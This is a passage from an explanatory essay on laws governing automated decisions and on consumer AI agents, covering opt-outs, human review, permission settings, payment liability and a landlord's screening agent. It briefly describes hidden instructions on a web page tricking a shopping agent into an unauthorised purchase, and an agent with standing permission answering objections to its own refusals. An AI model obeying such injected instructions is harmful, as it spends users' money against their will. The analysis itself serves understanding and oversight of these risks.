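The alternative must involve a human, because she has refused a decision made without one. It is less clear whether the employee may look at the same software's score. The rules don't cover software that only informs a properly involved human, so a landlord could argue that the employee may still look at the score.

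A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human. The reviewer needs much the same knowledge and authority as California requires for human involvement, and must consider any information the person appealing sends. The business must confirm that it has received the appeal within 10 business days and answer within 45 calendar days, or up to 90 days if it explains why it needs longer.

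The business therefore chooses whether to offer an opt-out or an appeal. If a landlord offers only an appeal, an applicant who distrusts the software can't avoid it, and the landlord will probably have let the flat long before 45 days have passed. If the landlord offers only an opt-out, she can avoid the software beforehand but can't appeal its decision afterwards. When an automated decision relies on consent under the GDPR, the applicant has a right to refuse automation at the start, or to accept it and then ask for a review.

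The rules also cover decisions to suspend or dismiss people, including independent contractors, so a ride-hailing driver could probably use them, although California's No Robo Bosses Act mostly leaves such drivers out. Suppose software suspends a driver's account on 1 March 2027 and the driver appeals the same day. The platform has until mid-April to answer, or until the end of May if it explains the delay. The appeal rules don't require it to reopen the account in the meantime, so the driver could lose nearly 13 weeks' income from the platform.

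Employers and colleges do not have to offer the opt-out or the appeal when they choose whom to hire or admit, if they use the software only to assess how well the applicant would perform at work or in the course. The software must also work for that purpose and not unlawfully discriminate. A separate exception with similar conditions covers how employers allocate work and set pay.

The first condition excludes some tools, such as one that scores an applicant's interest in joining a union, which isn't performance at work under the rules. But the regulations set no maximum error rate for a tool that "works", and the employer is the first to judge whether its own software does. The employer must tell applicants which exception it relies on, and they can still ask how the software reached its result. But if a résumé tool rejects a good candidate, these rules don't entitle her to have a person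 read her résumé.

### South Korea's right to refuse

South Korea's privacy law appears to give people a stronger right. Article 37-2, in force since March 2024, lets a person refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties. According to the English text in Prighter's *Rights of Data Subjects for Automated Decision*, the organisation must then either not apply the decision, unless it has a compelling reason to do so, or take measures such as having a human process the case again.

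This right applies to decisions a machine has already made, whereas withdrawing consent under the GDPR does not affect them. It could also help before any review is complete, if the organisation chooses not to apply the decision. That would be very useful to a driver whose account had been closed, because it would reopen. Someone refused a service would gain less, because the company would not yet have accepted her and she would still need a human to decide.

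However, people lose the right to refuse an automated decision if they consented to it beforehand. According to Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making*, they also lose it if the law specifically provides for the decision or if the decision is necessary for a contract. Ius Laboris' *New data protection rules in South Korea* (2024) explains that people who clearly learned of the automation in advance through consent, the law or a contract can only ask for an explanation or a review. If they submit further information, the organisation must consider whether to take it into account and tell them the result without delay.

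It is unclear whether a human has to carry out this review. Baker McKenzie lists human review among the rights in Korean law, but Article 37-2 mentions human involvement only as an example of what an organisation can do.

Consent therefore has almost opposite effects in the two systems. Under the GDPR, consent makes the automated decision lawful, but it also gives the person the right to human intervention. In South Korea, organisations may automate decisions without consent, and a person who consents loses the right to refuse the result. A Korean company has a reason to put a consent box on its form even if it could automate the decision without one.

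Marta would have to rely on a different law in South Korea as well. As of January 2025, a similar article of the Credit Information Act took precedence for automated credit evaluation. Baker McKenzie reports that it lets credit evaluation companies refuse a request if complying would make it difficult to establish or maintain a financial transaction. A lender could probably describe many requests that way.

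### How many people know and complain

People can use these rights only if they know about them. PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (2026) describes a survey of 1,480 residents that the research firm Invior conducted for the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens in April 2025. The regulator published it a year later. In the survey, 37% did not know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions. Respondents knew their other data rights much better, with 81% aware that they could have their data corrected or deleted.

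The remaining 63% probably includes some people who were guessing. The survey also listed an invented right, "the right not to be treated by a computer", and 37% of respondents believed it existed. Someone who accepts an invented right may well have accepted the real one without having heard of it. The survey may also overstate awareness because only 15% of the panel members Invior invited completed it, and people interested in the subject were probably more likely to do so.

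Even people who know about the right may not realise that they could use it. Only 39% of respondents thought that an algorithm was a likely cause when several large companies rejected the same job applicant. The share was 36% for a man who had waited a long time for social housing and never been invited to a viewing. The housing example comes from a real case. The man, Jason, had heard nothing, so he had no decision to contest. He asked for a copy of his data and discovered that software had miscalculated his income and excluded him at the first stage.

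People who are refused may not know that a machine could have made the decision. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that rejected credit card applicants get no explanation that would alert them to this possibility (openparliament.ca).

It is harder to establish how many people ask for a review and how many succeed, because the GDPR doesn't require organisations to publish either number. The Dutch survey's figures on complaints are a rough substitute. About 19% of respondents said an organisation had made an adverse decision about them that it could not explain. Of these, 44% complained to the organisation, 5% contacted the regulator, and 39% did not complain to anyone. Among those who did not complain, 31% did not know they could, 27% did not know where or how, and 18% saw no point.

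The 44% probably overstates how many people would ask for a review of an automated decision. It comes from only about 280 people, who remembered a decision and knew something was wrong with the explanation. Many of them may have been complaining about decisions made by humans. Someone who gets a polite automated refusal with a plausible reason has less cause to object, even if the reason is wrong.

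### Sixty wrongful refusals

Marta's lender wrongly refuses 60 people a day. Suppose 36 of them know they can ask for a review, 9 of those ask, and 6 of the 9 get their loan. The other 54 remain wrongly refused. These rates are invented, though the share who know they can ask, 60%, is close to the 63% in the Dutch survey.

Better reviewers would help little. If they corrected all 9 cases, 51 people would still be wrongly refused. If the lender instead told everyone about the right, and a quarter of them still asked, 10 of those 15 would succeed, leaving 50 wrongly refused. Persuading half of those who already know about the right to use it would leave 48. Even if the lender did all three, 30 of the 60 would not ask and would still be refused.

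The lender's own statistics would not show this. Of the 600 people it refuses each day, 30 ask for a review. If 9 of these are wrongly refused, the other 21 are people whom a careful loan officer would also have refused. Six of the 30 reviews succeed, a rate of 20%. Counting only these 6 successes would underestimate the model's wrong refusals, because it leaves out wrongly refused people who did not ask for a review or whose review failed. Applying the 20% rate to all 600 refusals gives 120 wrong refusals a day, which is too high because the wrongly refused are about four times as likely to ask for a review as everyone else.

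A high success rate is weak evidence that a system works well for people who never ask for human review, and a low rate doesn't prove that complaints are unfounded.

### Making the way back work

The lender can increase requests for a human decision most by changing the refusal message. Marta agreed to automation by ticking a box and entering a code from a text message, so she should not have to write a letter to get a human decision. The message could give the main reason for the refusal beside a button labelled "Ask an employee to decide", with a place to upload documents. She is more likely to respond to "your income was irregular" than to a general statement of her rights, because she would know what evidence to send.

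California's rules already require something close to this for appeals, which must take minimal steps. They also forbid designs that make the more privacy-protective choice longer or harder than the alternative. In the Netherlands, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' draft guidance on explaining automated decisions would require organisations to tell people about their right to human intervention, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data protection authority closes consultation on guidance on right to explanation*. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, organisations would normally explain the process in general terms beforehand but would owe a personal explanation only on request. Marta would then have to make one request to find out what went wrong and another to have it put right. A lender could spare her the first by sending the explanation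 with the refusal, as UK law now comes close to requiring.

An applicant should be able to ask for a review without paying a fee or ending up worse off. Some penalties are less visible than a fee. If the lender records her request as a new credit application, other lenders may see it as a sign that she is desperate for money. A customer who is unhappy with a €2,000 credit limit may also decide not to contest it if the reviewer could lower it to €1,000. The lender can remove that fear by promising that a review will never produce a worse result than the original decision.

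The time limit should depend on how quickly the harm grows. A month may be acceptable for someone who wants to renovate a kitchen next year, but it is too long for someone applying for a flat. Missing the limit should also have a consequence. For example, a suspended driver's account could reopen automatically if the platform doesn't answer in time.

It is better to suspend a decision that takes away an existing income while it is under review. But fraudsters would also object, to keep their accounts open. South Korea's exception for compelling reasons suggests a compromise: the platform can keep an account closed during the review only if it has a specific reason, and it should then have an employee look at the case within hours. In a dispute over inflated fares, the platform could also let the driver keep working and hold back the disputed money until the review is over, but a driver suspected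 of assaulting a passenger can't keep working during the review.

Reviewers must be free to disagree with the model, so here too they should form a view before seeing the score. California requires appeal reviewers to consider what the person appealing sends them, but it also requires them to analyse the software's output, which an employer or landlord can easily put at the top of the screen.

Finally, the lender needs enough staff. Its four reviewers have a combined 1,680 minutes a day, so at 15 minutes per request they can handle 112 requests if they do nothing else. If a better refusal message raised daily requests from 30 to 150, the backlog would grow by 38 cases a day. After 20 working days, 760 people would be waiting, and a new request would take almost seven working days to reach a reviewer. A lender that makes reviews easy to request without hiring anyone will soon miss its own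 deadline, or its reviewers will start to hurry.

### Whether a manual track for a few people is wasteful

Human decisions add little to the lender's costs, which weakens the objection it could make that it bought the software to avoid employing loan officers and that a second system is wasteful when so few people use it. At €10 a case, the 40 applicants a day who choose a human from the start add 20 cents to the cost of each application, and 30 reviews on request add another 15 cents. Even if half of the 600 refused applicants asked for a review, the reviews alone would cost €1.50 per application.

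A better version of the objection is that the lender can afford the reviews but should spend the money on testing instead. In the example, 30 reviews cost €300 and correct 6 wrongful refusals, or €50 per correction. An employee who spends a seven-hour day checking 28 randomly chosen refusals costs €280 and finds about 3 errors, so testing costs roughly twice as much per error found. But supporters of open automation point out that a pattern in those errors can lead to a better model, which also helps people who never ask for a review.

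This is a good argument for testing but not for abolishing the manual track. Testing improves the next version of the model, but Marta needs her loan now. Some cases are also too unusual to form a pattern a tester would notice.

The objection is strongest for small organisations. At the same rates, a lender with 20 applications a day would have three or four manual cases a week. The cost per application would hardly change, but the employee would get little practice and might come to trust the model just because it has processed far more cases. Several small lenders could share a trained reviewer, but each would have to give that person the authority to overturn a refusal, and some may object to that more than to the expense.

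## AI agents that act for a user

An AI agent is software that carries out tasks for its user, such as buying, booking or sending messages, without an instruction for each step. When Marta applies for a loan, she can consent to automation, and an employee of the lender can review the result. If she has an AI agent buy her a train ticket, she both gives the consent and does the review. She can approve every action before the agent takes it, which resembles prior review. She can also grant standing permission, which means approving a class of actions in advance so that the agent stops asking about them.

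In one respect, Marta is a better reviewer than the lender's employees. She knows which train she wants, and she has a reason to check the booking because she pays for the ticket even if the agent chooses the wrong train. But the agent's actions can also affect people who have agreed to nothing. If it sends a client's unpublished manuscript to the wrong address, the client hasn't agreed to it, even if Marta approved the message.

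### Asking each time or allowing in advance

OpenAI offers both options in Dots. A dot is an assistant in ChatGPT that keeps working between conversations, using its own browser and the apps its user connects. OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026 for Pro subscribers. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that on 2 December OpenAI extended them to ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month, and brought them to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, where regulatory approvals had delayed the launch.

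Users choose what a dot can do on its own, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. For apps connected to ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes up to four settings. Under "Always ask", ChatGPT asks before it reads or changes anything. Under "Allow read actions", it asks only before making changes. "Allow low-risk actions" also lets it make minor changes without asking, and "Allow all actions" lets it do everything the app supports without asking. The standard account-wide menu doesn't include "Allow all actions", so a user who wants it has to grant it for a particular app or account.

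When ChatGPT asks for approval, it shows a card that describes the app and the proposed action. The user can decline, allow the action once or, in some cases, choose "Always allow". Choosing "Always allow" for one email also gives permission for later ones, and the user makes that choice while trying to finish a task.

OpenAI is stricter about money and requires a security check for every purchase made with ChatGPT Wallet, which lets a dot pay without seeing the user's card details, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). Steele (2026) explains in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card, and approves with a fingerprint or face scan. Only US subscribers can use it. OpenAI regards this as a starting point and expects users to delegate more over time.

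Spending limits are a compromise between approving each purchase and allowing them all. The technology blog Beeble gives a $200 limit per transaction and a monthly cap as examples. The transaction limit isn't much protection without the cap, since ten $190 purchases would stay within it but total $1,900.

Under separate browsing settings, a dot can ask before it opens each new website, or the user can choose "Always allow", which OpenAI does not recommend. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), the user approves a login once and the dot stays signed in until the session expires. The user has to take over for the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money.

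In a company, the employee who uses an agent may not be the one who set its permissions. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* says that these business agents need human approval by default before they change anything, but that whoever builds the agent can alter this requirement.

OpenAI decides whether an action needs additional review by considering whether it can affect another service, expose sensitive information, or be difficult to undo. These tests are sensible for protecting the user, but they do not measure how much the action matters to its recipient. One of OpenAI's examples is sending an email, which covers both declining a lunch invitation and refusing somebody a home.

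### Taking permission back

A user who regrets granting permission may have to revoke it in several places. Changing an app's setting from "Allow all actions" to "Always ask" restores the prompts but leaves the app connected. The user has to disconnect the account to prevent future access, and the company behind the app may have separate controls for unlinking it. To sign a dot out of a website, the user clears that site's cookies in the dot's browser.

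Users can also pause or delete a dot, and a new activity view lets them stop or redirect a task in progress. They have less control over what the dot remembers. Xcelcor reports that users can't view or delete a dot's individual memories, and that turning off ChatGPT's memory stops ChatGPT and the dot from sharing memories but doesn't remove those the dot already has.

Like withdrawing consent under the GDPR, revoking an agent's permission affects only its later actions. Marta can stop her agent from sending more messages, but that doesn't remove her client's manuscript from a stranger's inbox.

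### How often users say yes

Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs software. By default, it asks the user before it runs a command or modifies a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts. It warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve after enough prompts.

The 93% approval rate doesn't prove that users were fatigued, since most of the actions may have been harmless. Like the override rates of professional reviewers, it doesn't show whether users rejected the right actions, though automation bias makes some mistakes likely.

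Users also change their settings as they gain experience. In Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. After roughly 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%, as The Decoder reports. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

Many of these users seem to have moved from approving actions in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. They had to change a default to do so. The research on consent shows that most people leave defaults alone, so this suggests that these users wanted more automation, though some may only have wanted fewer interruptions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* also suggests that part of the change reflects users adjusting the product to their preferences.

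The trend is weak evidence of how people will supervise an agent that shops for them, for two reasons. People who had a bad experience early on may have stopped using the product, so those who reach 750 sessions are probably more satisfied than the average beginner. Mistakes in software work are also unusually easy to stop or undo. A programmer can interrupt an agent halfway through a task and restore an earlier version of a file, whereas a purchase may be complete before the user notices it.

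### Who pays when the agent gets it wrong

EU payment law already limits standing permission. Under the second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. For most online payments, the payer must also pass a security check tied to the exact amount and recipient. If Marta approves €129 for one shop, her approval doesn't cover €149, or €129 for a different shop.

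The rules allow some automation. A bank may skip the check for payments of up to €30, within limits, for repeated payments of the same amount to the same recipient, and for payments to recipients the customer has listed as trusted. A customer can also give a merchant a mandate, as with a subscription, and pass the check only when she sets it up. If the mandate didn't state an exact amount and the merchant takes more than she could reasonably have expected, she has eight weeks to ask her bank for a refund. A shopping agent is much harder to fit into these rules, because such a mandate covers one known merchant and the agent needs authority to pay whichever merchant it finds.

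US law puts more weight on whether the user gave authority. A credit card holder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use, but use counts as authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. A debit card holder who gives someone her card is liable for that person's transfers until she tells the bank to stop accepting them. Legislators wrote both rules with people in mind, but a bank could argue that giving an AI agent standing permission is much like handing over the card.

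Suppose Marta lets an agent spend up to €200 on train tickets, in a system that permits this, and it buys a €180 ticket for the wrong day. She authorised purchases of that kind, so she will have trouble calling the payment unauthorised, and any refund will depend on the seller's terms. Now suppose hidden instructions on a web page trick the agent into buying €180 headphones instead. OpenAI acknowledges that its protections reduce this risk without eliminating it. Marta never permitted the agent to buy headphones, so she has a much better claim against her bank. But both purchases may look to the bank like valid €180 payments.

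According to Beeble, Visa applies its standard dispute rules even when an agent makes a purchase the user did not intend to authorise. That would help Marta with the headphones, but a blog post is weak evidence for such a broad promise. OpenAI is more careful, stating only that its wallet preserves existing card protections "for eligible disputes".

A purchase by an AI agent usually binds the user, whether or not the bank refunds the payment. Software can't be a party to a contract, so the law generally attributes its actions to the person who uses it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every US state has adopted, two computer systems can form a contract even if no human knew about it or reviewed the terms. In Quoine v B2C2 (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led a trading firm's software to sell at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed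 the trades, but Singapore's highest court held that it had no right to. To decide whether the seller had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the software.

A human assistant who exceeds her authority doesn't always bind her employer, and she may have to compensate the other party herself. An AI agent has no money to pay compensation, so the user bears the loss unless the seller or the developer does.

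A model law that the United Nations' trade law commission adopted in 2024 would soften this in any country that enacts it. It would stop a seller from relying on an automated action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if the seller knew or should have known that. A shop that received an order for 400 kettles from a private customer's agent would then have good reason to confirm the order before sending them.

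European consumers have a more practical protection in the right to cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. If Marta's agent orders the wrong shoes, she can return them. But the right doesn't cover hotel rooms for fixed dates, concert tickets or train journeys, which are obvious things to ask an agent to book. A user who wants fewer prompts would do better to give standing permission for shoes and keep approving each hotel booking.

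### When the agent decides about someone else

The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activity, so Article 22 doesn't apply when Marta's agent chooses the guests for her birthday party. If she has it choose a subcontractor for a translation, she is acting in business and legally counts as the "organisation", even though she works alone.

Most of what an agent does in business, such as rejecting a plumber's quote, isn't a significant decision because it has no serious effect on the other party. Ending a tenancy is significant because it seriously affects the tenant. Users grant permission by type of action, but whether a decision is legally significant depends on its effects. For example, a small employer who lets an agent "deal with routine email" may find that the agent has turned down a job applicant.

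Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer, thinks existing data protection rules are well suited to this problem. Min argues in *The ADM moment* that AI-specific laws regulate systems when they enter the market, whereas privacy law applies each time software processes personal data. This seems right, because an agent that is harmless when it books a restaurant can make a significant decision an hour later. Min also argues that accuracy becomes a weaker reason for human oversight as machines become more accurate than people, but that rules on automated decisions will remain justified because they rest on self-determination. Aziz Huq, who doubts that people have a general right to a human decision, would contest that. If Min is right, the self-determination at stake belongs to the person affected by the decision, and the user's settings do not protect it.

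The ICO published a call for evidence on these questions on 8 October 2026 and closed it on 20 November. The call covered data security, transparency, accountability, automated decisions, fairness and purpose limitation, and lawful processing. Rijo reports that, for each theme, the document describes the problem, sets out what the regulator expects under existing law, and lists the evidence the ICO wants. The document is not binding, but the responses will inform the ICO's statutory code. The ICO has also promised workshops with industry on what agents can do and how developers reduce the risks to privacy.

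One question is who counts as the controller when an agent uses personal data. If only the user does, a private individual may have to explain a decision made by a system whose workings only its developer knows. The bank in the SCHUFA case was in a similar position. If the developer is also a controller, the person affected can ask the developer for an explanation too.

The ICO has not suggested that agents will get special treatment. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) quotes the ICO's Richard Nevinson as saying, "Autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance." When Meta launched its agent Muse in Britain in November, the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) said that both users "and the wider public" must be able to understand and control how the product uses their data. A settings menu gives that control only to users. Meta agreed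 to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, and OpenAI accepted a similar one for Dots on 2 December, according to KBY Technologies' *ICO Says OpenAI Agreed to Voluntary Monitoring of Dots*. These schemes let the ICO monitor how the products develop, but they don't give people who receive an agent's message any new way to object.

### A landlord's agent

Henrik lets out a flat in an EU city and receives 80 applications in a weekend. He has an AI agent read the emails and attached documents, rank the applicants, invite the best six to a viewing and send refusals to the other 74. Marta, one of the 74, earns enough over the year to afford the rent, but the agent ranked her low because she earned nothing in some months.

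A refusal like this probably counts as a significant decision, since it concerns housing and ends Marta's chance of getting the flat. Henrik could object that one landlord's refusal is a small matter when there are other flats, but this is less convincing if many landlords use the same agent, because it may then refuse her each time for the same reason. The household exemption doesn't cover Henrik, because renting out property is a commercial activity.

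Suppose Henrik has set the agent to ask before it sends any message. It shows him 80 cards, and he spends five seconds on each, finishing in under seven minutes. He has full authority to change any result, but Marta's card contains a polite refusal and not her tax returns. He has checked that the email is fit to send without considering whether she should get a viewing. That is unlikely to be meaningful human involvement, so the decision is still automated. To make the decisions himself, he would have to open the applications, which would take 6 hours and 40 minutes at five minutes each.

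Suppose instead that Henrik has chosen "Always allow". The agent sends the refusals while he sleeps, with no human involved, so he now needs an exception under Article 22. Explicit consent would provide one, but it has to come from Marta, the person the decision is about. Henrik can't give it for her, and neither could her bank. Although he agreed expressly and in advance to let the agent act, his permission only lets it use his email account.

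Henrik could ask applicants for consent in the listing by explaining that software will choose who gets a viewing and offering to read their applications himself instead. If 20 of the 80 applicants chose that, he would need 100 minutes. It is doubtful that the others would have consented freely, though. With 80 people competing for one flat, they may fear, as job applicants do, that declining would count against them.

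The contract exception might serve the landlord better. If a court reads "necessary" generously, he may let software choose the tenant, although a stricter court would point out that he could read 80 applications in a day. Neither reading permits automated decisions based on sensitive data, so he should tell applicants not to send bank statements.

In the UK, Henrik wouldn't need Marta's consent for a decision that used no sensitive data, but he would have to tell her about the decision and let her contest it with a human reviewer. California's privacy law mostly covers larger businesses, so its rules on automated decisions would probably not apply to a landlord with one flat.

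If Marta also has an agent, and it fills in her application and ticks a box agreeing to an automated decision, she probably hasn't given explicit consent. Even if she had allowed it to complete forms, she did so before she had heard of Henrik or knew what his software would look at, so her agreement was neither specific nor informed. To get her explicit consent, the agent would have to show her the text and let her answer.

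If Henrik relies on consent or the contract exception, Marta can ask for human intervention. She would naturally do this by replying to the refusal, but under "Always allow" the same agent that refused her could read and answer her request. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) indicates that users can set their own rules for dots, so Henrik should write one telling his agent to forward every objection to him without answering it. He should also keep the flat open for a few days after the refusals go out, because once somebody else has signed the lease, he can reconsider Marta's application but can't offer her the flat.

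The simplest course is for Henrik to choose the tenant himself. The agent can still check that applications are complete, ask for missing documents and book the viewings, all under standing permission. Henrik then reads the 80 files without seeing a ranking and does not need anyone's consent to automation. This takes most of a working day, which is reasonable for one flat that he lets every few years. A company that lets 50 such flats a year would need about 333 hours, or more than eight weeks of one employee's time, and would be far more tempted to leave the choice to the agent.
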